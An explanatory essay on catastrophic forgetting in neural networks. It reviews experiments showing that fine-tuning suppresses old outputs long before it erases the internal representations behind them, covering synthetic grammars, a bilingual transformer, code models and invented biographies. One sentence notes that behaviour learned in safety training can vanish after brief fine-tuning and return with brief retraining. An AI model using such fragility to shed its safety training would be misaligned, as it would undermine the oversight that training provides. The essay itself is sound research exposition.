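Luo and colleagues also fitted a linear probe to identify the symbol behind a given part of a sequence. They trained it only on kept rules, unlike the probes in the image experiments, and tested it on deleted ones. A probe refitted on old examples can learn the old task from their labels, but one that has only seen p as xy can recognise zz as a p only if the network represents the two similarly. Guessing would succeed one time in 24, and a network that had never trained on the deleted rules should do no better, because the rules are random. The researchers didn't train such a network for comparison, but their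 design makes it much less necessary than it was with photographs.

They fitted a probe at the input and after every layer and reported the best score, so that they would detect an intact representation at any of these points. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. It means that the network no longer links zz to the other expansions of p. It doesn't mean that all information about zz has gone, because the tokens zz are part of the input and a new probe trained on labelled examples of zz might well learn to identify them.

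The last measurement uses the network's own predictions. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero. The researchers measured the loss on the last token for three sets of test sequences, all grammatical in the original language:

| Test set | Rules used | Example in the small grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept rules throughout | xyxz |
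| Deleted | Deleted rules throughout | zzyy |
| Deleted in context | Kept rules on the path from the root to the last token, deleted rules everywhere else | zzxz |

In the full-size grammar, a sequence in the deleted-in-context set uses four kept rules and 11 deleted ones. In the small example, the equivalent test is to predict the fourth token after zzx. In the small grammar's fine-tuning data, the third token is always x, and the fourth is z if the sequence began with a p or an r, and y if it began with a q. Anyone who recognises zz as a p knows the fourth token is z. Otherwise, the only clue is that z is twice as common as y.

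### What failed first

The rate of deleted rules in the sequences the network generated fell quickly from one half to nearly zero, first at the lowest level and last at the root. Some sequences were ungrammatical early in fine-tuning, but these soon became rare, so the network had switched to the kept rules. The loss on the deleted set rose at the same time and kept rising for the rest of training.

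Meanwhile, the representation hardly changed. The similarity q^R stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps, moving towards the value from the control, in which the researchers had substituted a different symbol. In terms of the small grammar, the network's representation of zz was becoming only as similar to that of xy as to that of an expansion of q. This decline began at about the same time at all three levels, although the network had learned the levels one by one and had stopped producing them in order.

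On the deleted-in-context set, the loss first fell, as it did on the kept set, then stayed close to the lowest value possible under the restricted grammar. It began to rise only when q^R began to fall. For most of the time between the loss's initial fall and its later rise, the network almost never produced the deleted rules but still used them to predict what came next. Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to the consistent pressure of the new data, and the slow one to random noise that builds up over many parameter updates.

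These results come from four runs, each with its own random grammar and starting parameters. The same pattern appeared with eight or ten expansions per symbol, again with half of them deleted. The representations began to change earlier with six expansions than with eight or ten, but the networks for the two larger grammars were also pretrained for ten times as long, so grammar size may not be the reason.

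### Why the context test says more than a probe

A successful probe would not have shown that the network still used the deleted rules. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), networks encoded properties that their task did not require, and a probe could detect a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks trained to count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations belonging to the objects changed the network's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer.

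The deleted-in-context test avoids this problem because the loss stays near its minimum only if the network itself correctly interprets the deleted rules that matter for the last token. The result is therefore evidence that the network still used old knowledge that its own output no longer showed.

The test depends mostly on nearby tokens, though. According to a formula in the *Scaling Laws* paper by Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss that more context could still remove is multiplied at each level by the number of expansions divided by the number of symbols. In the restricted grammar, this ratio is 3/24, or one eighth. A network could therefore predict the last token almost as well without interpreting the first half of the sequence, so checking whether it interprets that half requires a different test.

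### Continuing an old sequence

Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned network the first eight tokens of a sequence from the original language and let it write the other eight. Each rule in the first half had an even chance of being a deleted one. This is similar to prompting a language model with the kind of text it no longer writes, but it didn't bring the old behaviour back. Once the network had stopped producing deleted rules, nearly every rule inside the half it wrote was a kept one, and the rate of deleted rules there continued to fall for the rest of the fine-tuning.

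The rule at the root shows whether the network had interpreted the first half correctly. This rule joins the two halves, so the network has to write a second half whose top symbol forms a valid pair with the top symbol of the first. Of the 576 possible pairs, 72 are kept root rules, so a network that ignored the first half would produce one about one time in eight. But after the fast change in output, the large majority of sequences had a kept rule at the root. For a few first halves, no kept rule was available, and the network produced a deleted rule or an invalid pair. For the other first halves, deleted rules appeared at the root in only a few percent of sequences.

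Much later, the share of invalid pairs rose sharply as the loss on the deleted-in-context set increased. Invalid pairs were still almost absent when the first half contained only kept rules, so the network could join halves as well as before but had lost the ability to interpret a first half that contained deleted rules.

Deleted rules at the root also became more common at this late stage. Luo and colleagues attribute this to chance rather than a return of the old behaviour. If the second half no longer depends on the first, the two will sometimes form a deleted pair.

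### Relearning the deleted rules

To test relearning, the researchers retrained copies of the network from different points in the fine-tuning on the full original grammar. They counted the steps until the rate of deleted rules in the network's own sequences returned to 0.45, close to the original 0.5. For comparison, they trained a randomly initialized network on the same data. This test used only one random seed, so the exact pattern is less certain than the main results.

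Copies taken after the fast change in output but before the slow change in representations relearned levels 2 to 4 faster than the new network learned them, especially the higher levels. Later copies had a smaller advantage. The last copy, which had lost its representations of the deleted rules, was still faster than the new network at the root but slower at levels 1 to 3. The quick revival that Jain and colleagues reported fits the earlier period, when the output has changed but the representations are intact.

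However, relearning began to slow down while the linear probe was still close to perfect, so lost representations can't be the only cause. Continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable, as the rising loss on the deleted set shows, and retraining needed more steps to reverse this. At the lowest level, the fine-tuned network always relearned the rules more slowly than a new network learned them, even while its representations were intact. A new network learns these rules in very few steps, whereas the fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Slow relearning therefore doesn't show that a representation has been lost.

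The comparison with a new network has another weakness. The new network had learned no rules, while the fine-tuned one still had the kept half, which might make the deleted half easier to learn. A better comparison would be a network trained only on the kept rules before moving to the full grammar. Luo and colleagues included such a network in their bilingual experiment, but not here. The last copy still had the kept rules but was slow at levels 2 and 3, which suggests that the kept rules alone don't help very much. However, suppression was also strongest by then, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the kept rules.

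### Redrawing one level of rules

Deleting rules is a mild change, because the new data never conflict with the old. Luo and colleagues also tried a more disruptive change, randomly redrawing all the rules at one level and leaving the other levels alone. In the small grammar, zz might then stand for r instead of p. They trained the networks on the changed grammar for 1.25 million steps, with four runs for each level.

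After an initial adjustment, the loss was about what one would expect from a network that had learned only the rules below the changed level. The network could still predict a good deal from local structure if the change was at the root, but it did about as badly as random guessing if the change was at the bottom. The network then relearned the grammar level by level, starting from the changed rules. This took much longer than the initial adjustment, and longest when the changed rules were at the bottom.

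To track changes in the representation, the researchers replaced one symbol with another, as in the control for q^R. The similarity rose towards 1 for symbols just below the changed rules and for all those above, which means the representation depended less on what those symbols were. The similarity fell again as the network relearned them.

Every sequence in this test followed the new grammar, so the similarity measures only how well the network distinguishes the new symbols. As Luo and colleagues say, the rise doesn't establish a complete loss of the old representations. If zz used to stand for p and now stands for r, the network might still link zz to p in its earlier layers but no longer use the link, because it leads to wrong predictions. To find out, the researchers would have to give the network sequences from the old grammar and check whether it still represents xy and zz in the same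 way.

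## Why the representation lasts longer than the behaviour

When developers fine-tune a network on data that never use certain rules, every batch makes the network less likely to produce those rules, but none trains it to interpret them differently. Luo and colleagues use this asymmetry to explain the deleted-rule experiment. In their account, the gradient keeps pushing the output in the same direction, while only random differences between batches move the representation.

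### The size of the first push

Luo and colleagues use a simplified model to estimate how fast the output should change. Like the model of Ramasesh and colleagues, it has fixed features and a trainable readout. A token's context identifies a hidden symbol h, as zz identifies p in the small grammar. Each hidden symbol has a feature vector at right angles to all the others, so an update for one symbol doesn't affect the rest. The readout's scores for the v possible tokens determine their probabilities.

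With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for a token's score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. At the start of fine-tuning, the network still predicts the pretraining probabilities p_pre(y|h), while the new data follow p_ft(y|h). The first step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore changes the score of token y by an amount proportional to

(η/v) · [p_ft(y|h) − p_pre(y|h)].

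The factor 1/v appears because each hidden symbol occurs in roughly one context out of v. The score falls for tokens that have become less likely after h and rises for those that have become more likely. If the push stays about the same over many steps, the time needed to suppress a rule should be inversely proportional to the difference in the brackets.

The typical size of that difference is easiest to calculate at the lowest level, where the context is one token and the next token completes its pair. In the main grammar, with v = 24 symbols and m = 6 expansions per symbol, about six tokens can follow a given first token, each with probability 1/6. Fine-tuning keeps m_keep = 3 expansions, which leaves about three possible tokens, each with probability 1/3. Three probabilities therefore rise by 1/6, three fall by 1/6, and the other 18 stay at zero. The mean squared change is 6 × (1/6)² /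 24 = 1/144, so the typical change is its square root, 1/12, or about 0.083.

The higher the level of the hidden symbol, the less the deletion changes the probability of any one next token. About ℓ choices of expansion separate a symbol at level ℓ from the next token, so there are around m^ℓ routes between them in the original grammar and m_keep^ℓ in the restricted grammar. Because the rules are random, each route ends at a more or less random token, and a token's probability is the share of routes that end there. At level 4, the original grammar has 1,296 routes, so all 24 tokens have probabilities close to 1/24. The 81 routes left after deletion are also spread fairly evenly across the tokens.

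A share based on N random routes has a variance of about 1/(vN). If the old and new routes were unrelated, the variance of the difference between their shares would be the sum of the two variances. But the surviving routes are a subset of the old ones, and this overlap removes twice the old variance from the sum, which leaves the new variance minus the old:

δ_ℓ² ≈ (1/v) · (1/m_keep^ℓ − 1/m^ℓ).

Taking the square root and rearranging gives the typical change in probability,

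δ_ℓ ≈ √(1 − (m_keep/m)^ℓ) / (√v · m_keep^(ℓ/2)).

The result is zero if no rules are missing, as it should be, and 0.083 again at level 1. If the grammar keeps only a small fraction of its rules, the numerator is close to 1, and the suppression time should grow as m_keep^(ℓ/2). Luo and colleagues use this simpler scaling when they compare the theory with their measurements. For the main grammar, the two versions give the following times relative to level 1:

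| Level | Routes before | Routes after | δ_ℓ | Relative time, full formula | Relative time, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 0.083 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 36 | 9 | 0.059 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 216 | 27 | 0.037 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 81 | 0.022 | 3.8 | 5.2 |

Both columns have the levels in the observed order. Their times rise far less steeply from level to level than in pretraining, where each higher level took about six times as long as the one below. Luo and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning can reuse the hierarchy that pretraining had to build.

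The measured curves for the four levels line up when time is divided by m_keep^(ℓ/2), which is encouraging but isn't a close test of the derivation. Half the rules is too large a fraction for the simplified version to ignore the numerator, which is 0.71 at level 1 and 0.97 at level 4. Ignoring it overstates the gap between those levels by 37%, giving a factor of 5.2 where the full formula gives 3.8. If the curves favour 5.2, something other than the size of the first step must explain the difference.

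The discrepancy is larger in a smaller experiment, which used a grammar with three levels, 16 symbols and eight expansions per symbol. Fine-tuning kept two, four or six of the expansions. At level 1, the full formula predicts that suppression takes three times as long with six expansions kept as with two, while the simplified version predicts 1.7 times as long. Luo and colleagues report that the simplified scaling lines up the starting points of the decline, but they don't make the same comparison with the full formula.

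### Where the fixed-feature model fails

The model also assumes that the network behaves like a linear readout and that the initial gradient persists. Both assumptions are reasonable at the lowest level but less so at higher levels, where the correct prediction depends on non-linear combinations of hidden symbols. By the time the network adapts at those levels, the changes at level 1 have already altered the loss and its gradients.

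To see how much this matters, Luo and colleagues trained a linearized version of the transformer,

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + J(x) Δθ,

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained parameters, Δθ for the change in them, and J(x) for the sensitivity of the outputs to each parameter at θ₀. All parameters can move in this version, but the effect of moving each one is fixed. Over the first 100,000 steps, production of deleted rules at level 1 began to fall at the same time as in the real transformer. At the higher levels, the linearized version was slower, and its curves generally failed to line up under the scaling that worked for the real one.

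So the real network must adapt its features to suppress higher-level rules as quickly as it does, even though it still represents synonyms alike. This is consistent with the measurements of the representation, since features can change a good deal without separating zz from xy. But it means the derivation explains only the lowest level. Luo and colleagues call the agreement at the other levels an open problem.

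The derivation also differs from the experiment in its optimizer. It uses ordinary gradient descent, in which a smaller gradient produces a smaller step, while the experiment used Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would hardly slow Adam down. The effect of a given level's signal probably depends on its size relative to the noise and to the signals from other levels, but the derivation doesn't work out how.

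### Change without a steady push

In the small grammar, no fine-tuning sequence contains zz, so a parameter change that affects only the network's interpretation of zz leaves the training loss unchanged. The parameters are like a point in a valley whose floor consists of all the settings that fit the restricted data equally well. If a step moves the point up the side of the valley, the network's predictions on kept rules get worse and the gradient pushes the point back. The gradient does not correct movement along the floor, so the network may lose its interpretation of deleted rules there.

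The movement comes from the batches, because each is a small random sample and its gradient differs from the average over all the data. This noise never disappears, since even a perfect predictor can't determine which of the permitted expansions will come next.

Earlier work had shown that training can continue in this way after the error has stopped falling. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, added random noise to the training labels at every step. In one experiment, a model had to reconstruct a 100-by-100 matrix from a limited set of measurements. It soon fitted the measurements it had trained on, with or without the noise. It learned to predict new measurements correctly only when the labels were noisy, and that took much longer, on a timescale inversely proportional to the square of the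 learning rate.

In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) trained a linear network to reproduce its input x through a hidden layer. The network's output is WUx, where Ux is the hidden representation. For any rotation Q, replacing W with WQ and U with Q⁻¹U rotates every representation but leaves the output unchanged. The network's performance stayed stable, but the randomness of the training examples made the representations drift through these rotations. Representations of inputs that appeared more often drifted more slowly, which fits the idea that training on an input helps stabilise its representation.

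This is representational drift but not yet forgetting, because xy and zz remain as similar as before if all representations rotate together. The deleted rules are more vulnerable to forgetting because training maintains the representation of xy but lets that of zz move separately. Noise from data the network does see can still affect zz, because both depend on the same weights. In a related case, *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (2025) found that inputs a network learns to ignore can cause long-term drift in its representations of the inputs it needs.

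Noise in shared weights could also explain why the representations began to fail at about the same time at all three levels tested.

### What the learning rate should do

Adam's rescaling makes each update to a parameter roughly as large as the learning rate η, regardless of the size of the gradient. If the updates all have the same sign, t steps move the parameter a distance of about ηt. If the signs are random, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is η√t. Reaching a given distance D therefore takes

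t ≈ D/η under a steady push, and t ≈ (D/η)² under noise.

Suppose a parameter has to move by 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.0001, this takes 100 steady steps or about 10,000 random ones; with 0.0003, it takes 33 or about 1,100. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make suppression three times as fast and the loss of representations nine times as fast.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, derived the same two scalings for RMSprop, a close relative of Adam, in a simple case. If the gradient has a constant average g and much larger noise of size σ, then after k steps the average displacement is kηg/σ and the random part is typically about η√k. The average displacement overtakes the random part after about (σ/g)² steps. Over ten million steps, it would end up larger if g were more than about 1/3,000 of σ. The claim that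 nothing steadily erases the old representations is therefore quite strong, because even a weak steady push would eventually show.

Luo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003, using three random seeds. When they plotted the production of deleted rules against the number of steps times the learning rate, the curves coincided at every level. The curves for the similarity measure q^R and the accuracy of the linear probe coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate. When the two scalings were swapped, the curves no longer coincided. A tenfold increase in the learning rate therefore made suppression about ten times as fast and the loss of representations about 100 times as fast.

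The parameters' distance from their pretrained values also coincided across runs under the squared scaling late in training, and it grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps. Together with the timing of the representation loss, this is good evidence that noise causes the slow change.

It is weaker evidence that the change has no direction. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, show that noise can itself produce directed movement. Random steps carry the network up the sides of the valley, where slight differences in slope add up to a consistent drift along the floor of about η² per step. This drift also needs time proportional to 1/η². Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, extend the result to Adam. Adam first takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the valley floor, ignoring logarithmic factors. It then moves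 along the floor for on the order of 1/η² steps towards flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss less.

Such a drift might remove structure that the restricted data no longer require, and the learning-rate test would not distinguish it from a random walk. A steady drift in a constant direction would make the distance from the pretrained parameters grow in proportion to time, so the observed square-root growth suggests that most of the movement is random. But that distance combines 12.6 million parameters, and a small directed part of the movement could still cause much of the damage to the representations.

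The exponent isn't universal either. In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, which used ordinary gradient descent, the rate of drift grew with the cube of the learning rate. The gradient had no component along the valley floor until noise moved the network off it, and the size of those displacements also depended on the learning rate.

A low learning rate therefore preserves more of the old representations, even if developers train long enough to reach the same suppression. Suppression takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, during which the random displacement grows to about η√(1/η) = √η. With a tenth of the learning rate, the network needs ten times as many steps but ends up with about a third of the random displacement. This may partly explain why Jain, Kirk and colleagues found so little internal damage with small learning rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*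 (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning language models with low learning rates tends to preserve the original model's features and capabilities.

### Stopping the suppression early

Fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable long after the network had almost stopped producing them. This continued training might be what eventually damaged the representations.

Luo and colleagues tested this with a modified loss that they call bounded suppression. Once an incorrect token's score is more than eight units below the highest score at that position, the loss no longer pushes it down. A difference of eight units makes the token about 3,000 times less likely than the top one.

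Under the modified loss, production of deleted rules levelled off at a small value instead of continuing to fall, but q^R and the accuracy of the linear probe followed the same curves as before. Continued suppression therefore can't have destroyed the representations. The test doesn't rule out a drift directed by the noise itself, because the modified loss keeps the noise from the remaining tokens.

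Varying the batch size could provide a further test. In the simple case that Malladi and colleagues analysed, larger batches reduce the noise σ and so speed up the steady movement, but the random movement per step stays the same because the optimizer divides by σ. As long as noise still dominates the updates, larger batches should make suppression happen earlier without speeding up the loss of representations. The grammar experiments all used batches of 128, so they don't test this.

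### Holding the parameters in place or shrinking them

If the old representations decay because the parameters wander, then limiting the wandering should preserve them. Luo and colleagues added a pull towards the pretrained parameters θ₀. After each Adam update, every weight that the pull applied to moved a small fraction ηλ of the way back:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ),

where λ sets the strength. The distance from θ₀ then stopped growing, and it stopped earlier for stronger pulls. A simple random-walk calculation gives a final distance proportional to √(η/λ), so a pull four times as strong should halve it. With a strong enough pull, the linear probe's accuracy stayed close to 100% for the whole run. The weakest pull only delayed the loss.

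The pull toward the pretrained parameters hardly affected the output. At every strength, production of the deleted rules fell at the same time and stayed low, though it stayed slightly higher under stronger pulls. A small change from the pretrained parameters was evidently enough to suppress the rules, and the fine-tuning gradient could maintain that change against the pull. The intervention is useful evidence for the mechanism because it separates forgetting in outputs from forgetting in representations within the same network and on the same data.

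The earlier paper *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* (2018) used the same method to fine-tune image networks and compared the activations of individual units before and after. The old activations predicted the new ones almost perfectly in the first layers (R² close to 1) and fairly well in the deepest ones (about 0.6). The pull kept much of the internal organisation in place in those networks too.

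Weight decay applies the same rule with zero as the target:

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ.

Weight decay gradually removes what pretraining put into the weights. Training on the restricted data rebuilds the parts that the kept rules need, but not those that only the deleted rules used. If the decay acted alone, a weight would keep about 37% of its original value after 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate η of 0.0001 and a weight decay λ of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical value of λ for training large language models, and describes 1/(ηλ) as the rough period over which a network's weights average its past updates.

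In the grammar experiment, weight decay did not change when the behaviour was suppressed, but it caused the representations to be lost sooner. When 1/(ηλ) was shorter than the time noise alone would have taken, the linear probe began to fail after about 1/(ηλ) steps, so stronger decay made it fail sooner. With weaker decay, noise caused most of the loss first, and the probe failed only slightly earlier than it would have without decay.

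These timescales also imply that weight decay matters relatively more at low learning rates. If η is cut to a tenth, noise takes 100 times as long to erase a representation, but decay takes only ten times as long. If a developer lowers the learning rate to protect old representations, weight decay may therefore become the main cause of their loss.

The numbers don't transfer directly to ordinary fine-tuning, because Luo and colleagues held the learning rate constant. If it had fallen linearly to zero over the same number of steps, the variance of the random movement would have been a third as large and the total exposure to weight decay half as large. The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower selection of familiar data. When new data contradict the old rules, the gradient can act directly on the old representations, so they may no longer be protected by their irrelevance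 to the loss. Luo and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, in which the network trains on rewards for its own outputs.

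## Language models that lose a language or a skill

Real languages overlap more than randomly drawn rules do. English and French share an alphabet, many words and much of their sentence structure, so training on English could protect some of what a network has learned about French, or damage it directly. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated their grammar experiment with a small bilingual transformer, then with two published code models.

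### A bilingual network trained only on English

The training text was built from English and French web documents. Every sentence was machine-translated into the other language, and each document was rebuilt by choosing the English or French version of each sentence at random. A passage kept its topic while switching languages, so a French sentence could help predict the English one after it. A transformer with about 34 million parameters trained on 3.28 billion tokens of this text over 100,000 steps, then on ordinary English documents for another 100,000 steps.

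To measure the output, the researchers had the network write 1,024 short passages and identified the language of each sentence from its words. The share of French sentences fell rapidly, long before step 100.

The test of the representation compared each French sentence with a copy in which the words between the first and the last were shuffled. A network that can process French should represent the two differently. The activations at the last word remained distinct for about 100 steps and then quickly became more alike. The network's losses followed a similar pattern. Its predictions of French after French got worse early, while its predictions of English after French took longer to get worse.

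A network that still recognised French words could fail the shuffling test because it had lost French word order. Luo and colleagues also ran a context ablation, in which recognising words counts. They replaced every sentence before an English target sentence with an unrelated one in the same language, and measured how much worse the network predicted the target. Until about step 100, relevant French context helped as much as relevant English context. After that, the benefit of French context shrank to almost nothing, and by the end it was close to that of a network that had never trained on French.

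The network may have retained French and only stopped using it to predict English, but the relearning runs make this less likely. The researchers took copies from steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 of the English training, retrained them on bilingual text, and tracked their loss on French sentences. They compared these copies with the original bilingual network, a network pretrained on English alone, and a randomly initialized one.

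The copy from step 100 returned almost immediately to the original's level. Copies from step 1,000 onwards needed far more training, nearly as much as the English-only network, so by this test little French was left after 1,000 steps of English. The English-only network learned French faster than the random one, so comparing the copies with the random network alone would have made the general benefit of knowing English look like a memory of French. Because the copies were taken so far apart, the main loss could have come anywhere between steps 100 and 1,000.

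The order of events was the same when the researchers removed English instead of French, and when they replaced French with Turkish, whose syntax is much less like that of English. The result evidently doesn't depend on the two languages being closely related.

But the gap is far narrower than in the synthetic grammar, where the representations outlasted the behaviour by orders of magnitude. If French output had vanished by step 10, for example, its representations would have lasted only about ten times as long. One hundred steps cover 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the pretraining text.

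Random drift probably doesn't explain such an early loss either. The fine-tuning learning rate was 0.00006, compared with 0.0001 in the grammar experiment, so noise alone should have needed nearly three times as many steps to move a parameter the same distance. Weight decay is also too slow, since at the strength used it acts over roughly 170,000 steps, and runs without it looked much the same. But the two networks differ in many other ways, and Luo and colleagues couldn't repeat the test that had supported the noise account because they used only one learning rate for the bilingual fine-tuning. English gradients acting directly on weights that French also needs seem at least as likely a cause.

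### Two code models

For larger models, Luo and colleagues used the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for writing code. They automatically rewrote about 835,000 Python files to follow a single convention without changing what the programs did. In one experiment, they converted all tabs and other indentation widths to four spaces. In the other, they replaced all uses of the older % and .format() notations for inserting values into text with the newer f-strings.

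They claim a similar separation between output and representation here only "in limited cases". This is weak support, and even a clear result would be hard to interpret with this design. The old and new notations share most of their symbols, so a model could probably make sense of a % expression without any specific memory of the notation. The experiment also lacked a comparison model that had never seen tabs or % formatting, as the English-only network had served in the bilingual experiment.

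### Facts about invented people

Facts that cannot be guessed avoid this problem, much as random grammar rules do. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people, each with a randomly chosen name, birthday, birth city, university, major and employer, along with the employer's city. They trained a randomly initialized transformer on short biographies of 100,000 of them. They then taught it to answer questions about people in this group, such as their birthdays, and finally trained it on the same kinds of question about 20,000 new people.

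Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 steps of the new task. Zheng and colleagues thought it implausible that so little training could erase the facts, so they tried to recover them. They took copies of the network from throughout the new task, trained each for one pass through half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly 100% of the held-out questions correctly. Even the copy from the end of the new task, after 62,500 steps, answered 96% correctly.

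This is better evidence of memory than a refitted probe on photographs, because the retraining could teach the network how to answer but not the answers themselves. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, and with 67,200 possible birthdays and 300 universities, a network that had lost the biographies would have got almost everything wrong.

The 10% is the average probability that the network gave to the first token of the correct answer, and the 96% is the share of answers that were entirely correct. This difference in measures doesn't explain the gap, because plain fine-tuning scores 11% in the paper's comparison of methods, which by default counts only complete answers.

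Zheng and colleagues call the loss spurious forgetting and explain it with the informal formula "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge". Underlying knowledge is the connection between a person and an attribute, and task alignment is the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. In the experiment, task alignment is whatever returns after training on facts about other people, a definition that identifies the loss but doesn't explain it.

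For an explanation, they looked at the weights. The first 150 steps of the new task changed the weights in nearly the same directions as learning the old questions had, which they interpret as undoing the old alignment. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the bottom layers, those closest to the input. A simplified model with linear layers shows how such changes could hide knowledge without destroying it. If a layer computes Y = WX and an update ΔW satisfies WᵀΔW = 0, then the change in its output, ΔY = ΔW X, satisfies

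YᵀΔY = XᵀWᵀΔW X = 0.

The change is orthogonal to everything the layer produced before, so it adds to the old signal without removing it. But if W is square and has full rank, only ΔW = 0 satisfies the condition exactly, so the argument holds at best approximately for real weight matrices.

### Freezing the lower layers

The same model suggests that shifts build up from layer to layer, so Zheng and colleagues tried freezing the bottom layers while training on the new task. They compared this with several established methods, including elastic weight consolidation (EWC), rehearsal, and LAMOL, in which the network generates imitations of the old data.

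| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC, better setting | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| LAMOL, better setting | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Bottom 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Rehearsal with 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing beat every other method that didn't use real old data. LAMOL did poorly partly because the network invented many of its practice examples. The best frozen network still answered fewer than half of the old questions, although the recovery test suggests that ordinary fine-tuning leaves nearly all of the answers in the network.

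The gains were smaller in two tests on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a published chat model with eight billion parameters. When the model trained on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, freezing its bottom three layers raised its average final score from 47.4 to 53.2. When it had to learn new facts in ten stages, freezing one layer after the first stage raised its success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the beginning lowered it to 51.5%, because a network must be able to change its lower layers somewhat to take in new facts.

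Freezing layers would help whether the published model's knowledge was hidden or lost, so these improvements don't show which happened. The TRACE results are better evidence of hidden knowledge, because accuracy on a task sometimes dropped to zero and then rose again as the model trained on later tasks. Zheng and colleagues also found that behaviour learned in safety training can disappear after brief fine-tuning and return after equally brief retraining, and that freezing enough of the bottom layers largely prevents the loss.

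### Mistaking one task for another

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed a related explanation in 2024. According to *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), they argued that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task it faces but doesn't erase the capability. A prompt rarely states the task completely. A paragraph of French followed by a blank line could call for a translation, a summary or more French, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of summaries may produce a summary even if it could still translate. If so, a different prompt should be able to bring the lost skill back, and Kotha and colleagues found cases in which it did.

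This fits TRACE well because its tasks range from answering questions to completing code. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* also lists a 2024 study that attributed declines on TRACE mainly to models losing the ability to follow instructions.

The idea that the network infers the wrong task fits the biographies less well. The old and new questions differ only in the person they are about, so the wording gives the network no different task to infer. The continuation test in the synthetic grammar also showed that an old context does not always revive old behaviour. A wrong inference about the task is probably one of several causes of hidden knowledge.

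### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where old facts return without a new prompt, a probe or any old data. They also used invented biographies, but split the possible answers for each attribute, such as the list of cities, into two halves, one for the people in group A and the other for those in group B. They pretrained a small transformer on both groups, then trained it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

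Recall of group B barely changed at first. Recall of group A dropped to 12%, partly recovered as the network learned the new facts, and then slowly declined. At the lowest point, the network still ranked the correct answer above all others in A's half for 86% of the facts. It still distinguished between the old answers, but now ranked answers from the other half higher. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly, without a collapse.

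Palit and colleagues reproduced all this in a minimal memory with two layers of weights. The input for fact i is a key

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i,

where μ is common to all facts, e_i is a random direction specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the common part might come from a phrase like "The hometown of", and the specific part from a name. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state h. Normalization then rescales h to a fixed length, and the second layer turns it into scores for the answers.

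A training step on a new fact moves the hidden state of every fact with a similar key. Averaged over the new facts, the motion of an old hidden state is approximately

dh_old/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the mean gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their hidden states. All the old states therefore move together. If the new answers all lie in one half, the gradients agree and the movement favours that half. If the answers are spread over both, the gradients largely cancel.

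Normalization later reverses the movement. Because the length of the hidden state is fixed, a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies an individual fact. Let s be the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part. Then s changes in proportion to

σγ_shared − sγ_individual,

where each γ measures how much that part of the state favours the correct new answers over what the network currently predicts. At first the individual parts point to wrong answers, so γ_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the network has learned the new facts one by one, γ_individual is positive. The shift now gets in the way, and training removes it. In the minimal model without normalization, the old facts never came back.

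When the researchers subtracted the average change in the old facts' scores in the transformer, the collapse disappeared. Only the slow decline remained, caused by changes that differ from fact to fact. The drift in the grammar experiment has a different source, the noise of random batches, which never stops. In the minimal model, by contrast, damage accumulates only while the network still makes errors on the new facts.

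Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of lost task alignment, but it can't fully explain the earlier biography result. Zheng and colleagues drew the new people's answers from the same lists as the original people's, and accuracy still collapsed within 150 steps. Palit and colleagues saw only a slow decline when the new answers came from both halves. It may matter that Zheng and colleagues taught the question format in a separate stage after the biographies, so there was a recently learned skill to undo.

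### The same test in a pretrained model

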